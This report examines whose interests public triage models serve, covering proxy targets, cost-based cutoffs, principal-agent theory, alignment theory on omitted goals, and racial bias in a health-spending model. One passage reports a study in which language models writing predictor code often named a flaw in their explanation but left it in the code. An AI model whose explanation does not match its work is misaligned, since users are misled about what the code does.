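# Whose goals a public-service triage model serves when agency and citizen interests diverge

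## What triage models do and whose interests they touch

A triage model is a statistical model or fixed scoring rule that ranks people or cases so that a public agency can decide whom to act on first or how much to give. Agencies use such models to choose which benefit claims to check, which reports of child abuse to investigate, which homeless people to house first and which patients to offer extra care. They usually do this because they have more claims, calls or applicants than their staff and money can handle.

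*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agency without a model would typically use manual rules that put some categories of applicant ahead of others. Those rules also reflect goals. The priority categories for housing vouchers, for example, mix old ideas about the "deserving poor" with a preference for local people and a concern for health. A model makes an agency's goals more definite, because a computer needs an exact target and an exact rule, but it can also make them harder for outsiders to see. The agency, its caseworkers (the front-line staff who see the score and handle the case) and the people on the list often want different things from the model, so it matters whose wishes determine the target and the rule.

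### From records to a ranked list

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a housing tool that one US county had used for more than two years. The county first defines the population as people without housing who pass a few eligibility questions. Vacancies can serve fewer than half of the county's homeless people, which leaves a gap of more than a thousand a year. The county then chooses the target, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. It wants to know who would come to most harm without a home, but no database records that harm. The model instead predicts three recorded outcomes over the following twelve months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at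 least one jail booking. A target that stands in for something unrecorded is called a proxy. Finally, the input data come from the county's data warehouse.

Developers then train the model by fitting it to past cases to find which features of the records tended to precede the outcomes. To use the model, a caseworker presses a button, the system pulls the applicant's records and returns a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the applicant on the waitlists for that score. People whose county records go back less than 90 days answer a questionnaire instead. A worker who thinks a score is wrong can override it by using the questionnaire or, in rare cases, by filing a request for priority.

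The early steps deserve the most suspicion because a model can predict the wrong outcome very accurately. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines one way this happens. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. It needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention (Y(0)) given what it knows about the family (X). A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome. That estimate mixes families the agency left alone with families it investigated and helped. Where the help worked, families of that kind look safe in the data, so the model gives the next such family a low score. One remedy is to train only on past cases without intervention. This works if past decisions depended on nothing outside X that also affects the outcome, and if the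 agency left alone at least some families of every kind.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for such predictors. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the six older models never dealt with it in the child-welfare and healthcare settings. The five newer models did so in 23 percent of child-welfare answers and 2 percent of healthcare answers. In another 57 percent of child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but left it in the code. A prompt that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised success to 99–100 percent, and the newer models did nearly as well with just a plain account of how decisions affect outcomes. An analyst who already knows about the problem can therefore avoid it easily.

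In the standard set-up that Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe in *Aequitas*, an agency ranks everyone by score and acts on the top k, where k is the number of cases it can handle. How many of those k people really have the predicted problem then matters much more than the model's accuracy further down the list. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out how a fixed budget affects people on such a list. If there are 100 places, with 80 people in the top category and 50 in the next, everyone in the top category gets a place and the 50 share the remaining 20, so each has a 40 percent chance. Anyone lower down has none. If ten more people enter the top category, the chance in the second drops to 20 percent, though nothing about those 50 people has changed. If the agency instead gives each category a fixed share of the budget, every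 category gets some places, but some people in the top category may miss out.

Staff numbers can override much of an agency's stated policy when it sets a cutoff. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) sets out a rule in which the agency first finds the cutoff it would prefer after weighing missed cases, workload and differences between groups, and then the cutoff its staff can handle. If the second is stricter, it applies, regardless of the weights the agency chose. Ignoring capacity can make a tool less effective. In the simulations of *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), cutoffs chosen from predictions alone lost up to 40 percent of a tool's effect.

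### Tools that bring help and tools that bring scrutiny

A high rank from a triage model can bring a person help or scrutiny. Saleiro and colleagues separate "assistive" interventions, such as housing assistance, from "punitive" ones, such as housing inspections that end in fines and repair bills. In this report, a help tool guides the first kind and a scrutiny tool guides the second. The type of tool determines who is harmed by a mistake. A false positive is a person whom the model flags but who does not have the predicted problem. With a help tool, that person gets a service they don't need, and the worse error is usually the false negative, a person in need whom the model misses. With a scrutiny tool, the false positive faces a needless investigation. Saleiro and colleagues therefore advise agencies to watch false positives when the action could hurt people or is expensive, and false negatives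 when the action mostly helps.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion for RisCanvi, a system used to assess thousands of prisoners' risk of reoffending each year. Several equally valid models can give the same prisoner different scores. Because an overestimate harms the prisoner, who cannot see the scoring rule to contest it, the paper proposes using the lowest score. This would miss some additional reoffenders, but still far fewer than the deployed model misses.

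Some tools fall between offering help and imposing scrutiny. According to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), US child-protection hotlines take over 4.1 million calls a year, and "screening in" a call means opening an investigation into the family. The investigation may lead to services, so an agency can sincerely see it as help while the family experiences it as scrutiny. Even when a tool only offers help, the people it ranks highest may not benefit most. The model in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) ranks people by their risk of returning to jail. The study raises the possibility that those at highest risk need more than outreach can give, and that people at moderate risk would benefit more.

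### What each party wants

Agencies want savings, consistency and decisions they can defend. Moon and Guha attribute much of the appeal of ranking to the promise of "doing more with less", and Liu and colleagues warn that a model can make cost-cutting seem legitimate when a larger budget would serve the policy better than a better ranking. Agencies also have motives other than saving money. The county in Kuo and colleagues' study gave up its old questionnaire partly because it was slow and possibly inaccurate, and partly because it asked applicants whether they had traded sex for money or run drugs, which the county feared would retraumatise them.

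Caseworkers want a manageable caseload and room for judgement. One county worker said of telling people that their score qualified them for nothing, "we're both helpless in that situation." Workers also reported that the county discouraged overrides, though the study included only four county workers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a Swedish interview study in which public-sector professionals reacted mostly negatively to using AI to assess jobseekers' need for support, citing its opacity and the lack of consultation, among other things. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to recommendations about which employment programme would help a jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

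The people a triage model ranks want the payment or service the rules entitle them to, help when they need it, privacy, and sometimes to be left alone. One person's wishes can conflict. Participants in the county study worried that people who avoid hospitals and public offices after being treated badly there leave few records, and so score low. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about trading accuracy for speed in benefit decisions. The general public tolerated a modest loss of accuracy for a faster answer, while claimants were less willing to accept AI in the welfare system.

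Vendors want sales, and secrecy protects those sales. Many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build a model, so they buy one, often based on performance figures from a different population. Taxpayers want their money to reach the right people, so they have reason to dislike both fraud and wrongful refusals.

These parties agree on a good deal. Kuo and colleagues found that participants generally accepted that the most vulnerable should be ranked first, although some rejected ranking altogether and held that everyone has a right to housing. The participants' main complaint was that hospital stays and jail bookings are poor measures of vulnerability. In a fraud check, too, the agency and the honest claimant both lose when the model flags a correct claim, but the agency loses an investigator's afternoon while the claimant may go without money for food. They will therefore disagree about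 how many false positives are acceptable to detect one more fraud.

### Principals, agents and common agency

Economists describe work done for someone else as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, whose interests may differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. The agent may cut corners unseen (moral hazard) or may have known from the start that it was poorly suited to the job (adverse selection). Public services contain a chain of these relations, from voters to ministers to agency to vendor and caseworker. This account is incomplete. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) takes up the political scientist John DiIulio's objection that people in many well-run organisations work hard because of norms and values, and that incentives explain little of their effort. For example, a caseworker who fights for an applicant against a low score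 is hard to describe as a shirking agent.

Most agencies also answer to more than one superior. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models this case. Several principals, who value the possible outcomes differently, separately offer the agent rewards that depend on the outcome. The agent responds only to the total reward, so each principal can offset the others' offers and set a new total. The situation is stable only when none of them wants to do so. The principals then together pay the least that would induce the agent's action, but that action may be worse than the one they would have chosen jointly. They avoid this loss only if cooperating would have let them get their ideal action at the same cost as if they could observe the agent's work.

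This description fits an agency tolerably well when its finance ministry wants savings and its legislature wants coverage, but it fits the people on the waiting list badly. A principal in the model can offer a reward or penalty, which a claimant usually cannot, so an outcome can be efficient for all the principals without taking the claimant's interests into account. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman's *Common Agency and Coordination* applies the theory to government, but its principals are organised special interests that lobby over taxes, and people waiting for housing are seldom organised in that way.

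Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act on human intentions, have borrowed this vocabulary because designers also delegate. A designer gives a system a formal objective that only approximates the real one, and often cannot see how the system arrives at its outputs. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) sorts the resulting failures along three axes. The objective may be a poor proxy, the humans may lack information about the system, or the system may serve some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the rest. A perfectly transparent model that predicts exactly what the agency asked for can still fail the people it ranks. LaCroix therefore argues that a system is only ever aligned for someone, and to a degree.

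On LaCroix's account, an AI system, unlike a human agent, has no interests beyond the objective people gave it. For a triage model, the conflict of interest is therefore among the people around it. LaCroix divides them into "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects, but allows the groups to overlap. Caseworkers are hard to place in this division. As users they are shareholders, like the agency and the vendor, yet the county's workers did not know how the score was computed and often sided with the applicants.

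### Does the agency already speak for citizens?

LaCroix counts affected people among the principals. Economists use the word more narrowly, for those who delegate a task, and a claimant has delegated nothing to a fraud model. LaCroix's wider use amounts to a moral claim that the system ought to serve the claimant's goals as well. A serious argument against this claim is that citizens elect the government and the government sets the agency's objective, so that objective is the legitimate one. On this argument, a claimant who wants a different list had the same vote as anyone else and lost. In a parallel case from Bernheim and Whinston, shareholders disagree about a company's aims, but economists can treat them as a single principal because they have a procedure for deciding collectively.

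In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that an agency's choices do not necessarily match the public's interest, even though the agency acts for the public under powers the law delegates to it. Officials have reason to pick cheap or convenient proxies when the errors harm somebody else, and they may put too little effort into making good decisions when outsiders cannot tell. They also tend to guard hardest against mistakes that make headlines, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, while needless detentions go unnoticed. Automation shifts this discretion to whoever designs or buys the system. Cofone and Strandburg propose using the pattern of a model's errors to detect when it departs from the public's interest.

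This answers the claim that an agency's objective is legitimate because the agency is public, but it helps the ranked person less than it first appears to, because the principal in Cofone and Strandburg's account is the public as a whole. If a well-informed majority preferred quick, rough decisions about other people's benefits, an agency that made decisions that way would be a faithful agent. Dong and colleagues found that people who do not claim benefits overestimate how much accuracy claimants would give up for speed, even when paid to guess correctly. The study's 2024 preprint, Dong (2024), adds that claimants showed some insight into non-claimants' views. A majority can be entitled to decide and still be wrong about what the minority wants, so a vote is weak evidence that a system serves the people it ranks.

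Some of the people a triage model ranks have a legal claim, so part of the dispute does not depend on who counts as a principal. The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in which New Yorkers on welfare challenged the state for stopping payments without a prior hearing. The state called welfare a privilege. According to the encyclopedia entry *Goldberg v. Kelly 397 U.S. 254 (1970)*, the Supreme Court held that benefits are "a matter of statutory entitlement for persons qualified to receive them", and so a form of property that the state cannot take away without due process. In the opinion, as published on Open Casebook, the Court noted that the lower court had weighed the recipient's need against the wish to protect public funds and found that the latter did not justify skipping the hearing.

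Two years later, the Court limited this idea in *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a case about a university teacher whose one-year contract had run out. *The Demise of the Entitlement Doctrine*, an article in the Pepperdine Law Review, quotes the Court's requirement that a person have "more than an abstract need or desire for" a benefit to have a protected interest in it. The person must have "a legitimate claim of entitlement", and existing rules determine whether there is one. A qualified claimant whom a fraud model flags has a strong claim because the statute already entitles them to the payment, so the agency may not set money saved by wrongly withholding it against the claimant's loss. An applicant for one of too few housing units has a weaker claim, however great their need, unless the scheme's rules promise housing to everyone who qualifies.

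## How one ranking can serve one party and fail another

Even where the law fixes what an agency owes each claimant, it seldom settles whose claim the agency should check first. Suppose, for example, that five people, A to E, claim the same benefit, and the agency has staff to review two of the claims. A review may find an overpayment, which the agency recovers, or an underpayment, which it pays to the claimant. Either way, the review causes the claimant £100 worth of hardship, perhaps through a lost day's work or a late payment. Suppose also that the agency's model is perfectly accurate, so that the amount it predicts for each claim equals the average that reviews of such claims find.

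| Claim | Overpayment found | Underpayment found | Total error | Net gain to claimant | Chance of any error | Hours to review | Errors corrected per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,200 | £50 | £1,250 | −£50 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.045 |
| B | £600 | £50 | £650 | −£50 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.175 |
| C | £100 | £1,000 | £1,100 | £900 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.150 |
| D | £800 | £50 | £850 | −£50 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.038 |
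| E | £50 | £800 | £850 | £700 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.113 |

The claimant's net gain is the underpayment found minus the £100 of hardship. It excludes the recovered overpayment because the claimant was never entitled to that money, but C and E would still rank highest if it were subtracted.

A finance director who wants to recover money would choose A and D. An auditor who wants to correct payment errors in either direction would choose A and C. An adviser acting for the claimants would choose C and E. A caseworker whose manager counts errors corrected per hour would choose B and C, because B's file takes two hours and A's takes ten.

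| Goal | Claims reviewed | Overpayments recovered | Underpayments found | Net gain to claimants | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money recovered | A, D | £2,000 | £100 | −£100 | 18 |
| Total payment error | A, C | £1,300 | £1,050 | £850 | 14 |
| Net gain to claimants | C, E | £150 | £1,800 | £1,600 | 8 |
| Errors corrected per hour | B, C | £700 | £1,050 | £850 | 6 |

After paying out what it owes, the agency gains £1,900 if it reviews A and D and loses £1,650 if it reviews C and E. C is on every list except the one that maximises recovery. Better prediction could not make the lists match, because the predictions of what each review would find are already right. Someone still has to decide which findings matter most.

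University admissions offer a real parallel. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would sway each applicant. In one account they quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that could cover one needy student's full tuition and splits it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. These four pay the rest of their fees, so the university gains an extra $240,000 over four years. More accurate predictions would help the university but leave the needy student no better off.

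### How costs determine the cutoff

A real agency has thousands of claims and needs a rule for how high a score should trigger a check. Let p be the probability that a claim contains the problem, B the gain from a correct check and C the cost of a needless one (these letters have nothing to do with claims B and C above). A check is worthwhile on average if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

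p × B > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the agency should check a claim if

p > C / (B + C)

Medical statisticians use the same rule to decide when a predicted risk justifies treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it in this form, with a "profit" from treating someone who has the disease and a "loss" from treating someone who does not.

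Suppose a correct check recovers £1,000 and uses £100 of staff time, so B is £900. A needless check wastes the same £100. If the agency counts only its staff costs, C is £100 and the cutoff is 100 / (900 + 100), or 10 percent. If a needless check also causes an honest claimant hardship valued at £300, and the agency counts it, C becomes £400 and the cutoff rises to 400 / (900 + 400), or about 31 percent. If the agency also counts the same hardship for people it really had overpaid, B falls to £600 and the cutoff rises to 40 percent.

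If 100 claims each have a 20 percent chance of containing an overpayment, an agency with the 10 percent cutoff checks them all. It finds overpayments in 20 and makes a net gain of £10,000. The other 80 claimants, who are honest, suffer £24,000 of hardship between them, so the agency and claimants together lose £14,000. With the 31 percent cutoff, the agency would check none of these claims, even though the model and scores are the same.

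The formula also works in reverse, so a cutoff implies how bad one error is relative to the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5 percent threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent cutoff makes a missed overpayment 9 times as bad as a needless check, and a 31 percent cutoff makes it a little over twice as bad. An agency that picks its cutoff on the merits therefore assigns a weight to claimants' hardship, possibly zero, even if it has never discussed that hardship. If the agency instead checks as many claims as its staff can manage, the cutoff reflects its staffing more than its values.

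*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same treatment. A patient who dreads the side effects can wait until the risk is higher. Unlike the patient, a benefit claimant cannot decline a fraud check, so the agency's view of the trade-offs applies to everyone.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability. A score from 1 to 10, like the county housing tool's, only ranks people until someone works out how often people at each score have the problem.

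### Three gaps between the score and the goal

A score can fail to serve its goal for three reasons, each needing a different remedy: the target is wrong, the rule for acting on the score leaves out some harms or expenses, or the agency lacks the capacity to act on everyone who qualifies.

Suppose the agency in the example says it wants correct payments, but its model's target is recoverable overpayments. The model will rank C fourth of five, although C's payment is the second most wrong. Testing may not reveal the problem. Passi and Barocas point out that if the training and test data mislabel cases in the same way, the test can't show when the model is mistaken. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a partial check, which is to see whether the proposed target also predicts other outcomes related to the goal.

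Passi and Barocas also observed how a team arrives at a target. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, however, so the staff turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. They followed the market wisdom that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, and tried to predict who was above 500. Many of the ranges straddled 500, the models did little better than chance at separating the people in those ranges, and the company halted the project.

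Each substitution was reasonable enough, but together they changed who stood to gain. A model that matched borrowers to dealers would have given most borrowers some chance of an offer, but it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A model built on the 500 line would have dropped everyone below it, including people like those dealers had financed before, but it might have sent dealers some borrowers they would normally have turned down. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer, because that depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about dealers' bias. They found that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, and that business needs, cost and the available data shaped it far more. The definition of quality left out the borrowers' own interests because the dealers were the customers. This was one project at a private firm, and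 a public agency has duties to the people it ranks that CarCorp did not.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found similar pressures in education and healthcare, fields closer to public services, when they interviewed fifteen data scientists for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The data scientists wanted a valid target, one that measures what it is supposed to measure, but also one that was simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and affordable. When a target did badly on one criterion, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes into one, much as the county housing tool uses both hospital visits and jail bookings. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this improvising, which sometimes produced good solutions that nobody would have planned. A poor target is therefore weak evidence that an agency set out to favour itself. Still, the outcomes that are affordable and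 easy to predict tend to be the ones an agency already records for its own purposes.

**Omitted costs.** A model with the right target can still produce a list that harms people if the rule for acting on its scores ignores what the action does to them. In the example, reviewing A, B or D brings the claimant £50 on average and costs them £100. More accurate predictions of overpayments would not change that. The remedy is to change the cutoff or make the review less burdensome. If the agency in the cutoff example reduced the hardship of a needless check from £300 to £50, the cutoff that counts both costs would fall from 31 percent to about 14 percent, and the agency and honest claimants would disagree much less.

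Each of the five claims contains at least £650 of expected error, against £100 of hardship, so all five deserve a review if every pound of error counts equally and staff costs are ignored. The agency can review only two. Whichever two it picks, it will leave errors that it would have corrected with more staff, and a different ranking only changes whose errors those are.

How the agency measures capacity also matters. Reviewing A and D takes 18 hours. In the same time, staff could review B, C, D and E, leaving out only A. They would recover £1,550 instead of £2,000, but they would find £1,900 of underpayments instead of £100. The agency could consider this option if it limited reviews to 18 hours, but not if it limited them to two cases.

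Scarce staff can also protect claimants by accident. If an agency has time to check only claims with a probability above 50 percent, it checks the same claims whether its preferred cutoff is 10 percent or 31 percent. If it later automates its checks, that limit disappears, and leaving claimants' hardship out of the cutoff starts to affect who is checked. When a tool is used to offer help instead, more capacity usually benefits the people on the list.

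### What happens to goals the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of omitted goals. A person wants more of each of several features of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person hands the work to a machine whose objective includes only some of these features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective.

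In the five-claim example, the list that maximises recovery finds £100 of underpayments, the least that any pair of claims could yield. The rest go unfound because reviewing C or E would use a place that A or D could fill, even if nobody at the agency wants that outcome. The result depends on the invented figures, which put the large overpayments and the large underpayments on different claims. If both kinds of error tended to occur in the same files, a search for one would also find the other.

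A further theorem shows that optimising any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off, without limit, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content-recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the system optimises only the first two, total value rises, levels off and then falls. Optimising other pairs of goals leads to the same decline.

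The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because they guarantee harm only if the omitted feature can fall far enough, and sometimes it cannot. In one example, the world starts with two units each of happiness and beauty, and an optimiser pursues happiness alone. Beauty drops to zero, but happiness rises to about 4.25, so the total rises slightly. The conditions are also too strong, since they exclude every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail in those cases too. Neth suggests asking instead whether some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and whether every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If both are true, pursuing the proxy far enough does more harm than doing nothing.

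Neth therefore measures the loss from a proxy against both the best achievable outcome and the status quo. Suppose the agency in the example used to pick its two claims at random, finding £1,880 of errors on average and leaving claimants £580 better off. When it ranks claims by money recovered, it finds £2,100 of errors. For someone who wants correct payments, that is £250 short of the best list but £220 better than random selection. For the claimants, the same ranking is £1,700 short of the best list and £680 worse than random selection. The agency could truthfully report that its model had made payments more accurate, even though claimants as a group would have been better off under random selection.

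Adding the missing goals to the objective may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that include everything people care about but trade the items off at the wrong rates. They show that if people would regard even one efficient outcome as very bad, then some objective of this kind leads to an outcome at least that bad. An outcome is efficient if no feature can increase without another decreasing. For example, a restaurant system that optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. The paper does not estimate how often training would produce such an objective. But the problem doesn't require exotic assumptions. In the five-claim example, an agency that gave a pound of underpayment half the weight of a pound of overpayment would still review A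 and D.

This theory assumes a single true measure of value, which is a serious limitation for public services. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the combining of several people's preferences to future work, and Neth sets aside the problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats combining preferences as an alignment problem in its own right, and in triage it is the main one. An agency can use the theory to predict what is likely to happen to a goal it leaves out, but not to decide how much that goal should count. Neth does offer a suggestive comparison between omitted features and parties missing from a negotiation over fixed resources, who in a benefits office are actual people. A reasonable bargain would not leave all of them with nothing.

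Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The designer can require the machine to leave the omitted features as they are, or can revise the objective at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that revising the objective this way requires measuring every feature, even though the designer used a proxy because those features were hard to measure. Cross and colleagues prefer systems that optimise less hard, such as a "quantilizer", which selects from the top share of options instead of always taking the best. Under the agency's ranking by overpayments, a quantilizer could select C only if that share included fourth place.

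Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to pursue the proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop if they get worse. Neth thinks this could work in public policy, although an agency may keep going for legal or institutional reasons. It also depends on somebody noticing that things have got worse. An agency that reviewed A and D would see excellent recovery figures, and C, whose claim nobody had opened, might never learn about the missing £1,000.

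## What the model predicts: spending, agency action or need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. They had its inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely see all of these together, because vendors keep most such models private. Its makers built the model to predict the next year's medical spending, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker.

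For an agency that wants to find people in need, it is tempting to predict spending or the agency's own later actions toward a person, because it already has records of both. A child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts the agency's later actions. Both targets stand in for something the agency can't look up, and the agency influences the recorded outcome or has an interest in it.

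### Spending as a stand-in for illness

High-risk care management programmes, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied, give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so a health system wants to offer them to the people who would gain most. Because that gain is hard to estimate, health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will gain most, and developers use predicted spending to measure need. Both private firms and government agencies build and use tools of this general kind, which by industry estimates score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

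The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, about 29 percent of them through Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

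At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends on what doctors write down, so Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood tests and blood pressure readings. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is a good measure of how large the gap was. It is a poor forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the model was meant to predict, which nobody choosing patients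 in advance could know.

Better forecasts of spending would not have closed the gap. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 percent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, so by this measure the model treated the two groups alike. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If one patient will cost $9,000 next year and another, equally ill, will cost $7,199, a perfect spending forecast must rank the first higher.

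Earlier research suggests several reasons for the difference in spending. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The kinds of spending differed too. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they cost more in emergency visits and dialysis. This is roughly what one would expect if many of them got treatment late.

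An insurer still has a legitimate reason to predict cost, because the programme exists partly to save money and can save little on patients whose care would have cost little anyway. Claims data also measure spending well. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A patient with several untreated illnesses and small bills offers little prospect of savings, since proper care would probably raise spending at first, but that patient may have the most to gain from that care.

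The argument for predicting *total* spending is weaker than it seems, though. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mostly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that wants savings should therefore care most about avoidable spending, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, identical except for the target, on the same hospital's data and compared the 3 percent of patients that each ranked highest.

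| Target | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted avoidable spending identified more avoidable spending than the total-cost model did, more illness, and about 50 percent more Black patients. It did worse only at identifying total spending, much of which the programme can't reduce. So a health system could have dropped the total-cost target and still pursued savings. The illness model identified 18.2 percent of avoidable spending, nearly as much as the total-cost model's 18.7 percent. A health system that switches from predicting avoidable spending to predicting illness loses some potential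 savings but reaches more sick people.

Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if enrolment had followed the score alone, and 26.9 percent if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This required no change to the input data and no new fitting method. The combined target also kept some weight on the insurer's goal.

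### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Seven years later, some organisations still select patients by cost. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, published in June 2026, describes high past spending, especially the top 5 or 10 percent, as one way health systems have looked for high-risk patients, but argues that it has mostly not led to successful programmes. One reason is that a very expensive year is often a one-off, and the patient's costs fall the next year without any help. This is a problem even by the insurer's own goals, but it applies less to the model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, which forecast future cost instead of ranking patients by past cost. A vendor executive writing in HIT Consultant (2026) similarly complains that many risk scores show who was expensive but fail to identify who is getting sicker, although vendors of newer scores have an obvious reason to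 say so. It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by past cost.

Researchers also continue to build cost predictors. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to address disparities in care by making predictions more accurate and equitable for high-need patients. More equal accuracy is useful to an insurer setting budgets. But the 2019 model already predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so improving this accuracy would not have moved sicker Black patients up its list. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) explains to actuaries that predicted spending can be a proper basis for setting prices and financial reserves but the wrong one for deciding who gets additional care.

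An insurer might find it hard to repeat the 2019 comparison. *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, another 2026 study, used claims data on 350,463 patients, mostly from the Washington and Baltimore area. Nearly half had no recorded race or ethnicity, which the study describes as a familiar problem with such databases. With data like these, a gap between groups can persist for years without anyone being able to measure it.

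Other developers have changed the target. The model in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays instead of cost. In its evaluation data, 8.9 percent of Black patients had an unplanned hospital stay, against 4.4 percent of white patients, so a model with the new target should tend to rank Black patients higher. But the target still measures use of care, so it will miss people who stay away from hospitals, a problem similar to one that participants in Kuo and colleagues' housing study feared. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a way to compare targets before building a full model. Its method identified the least biased of three targets (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illnesses) using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data.

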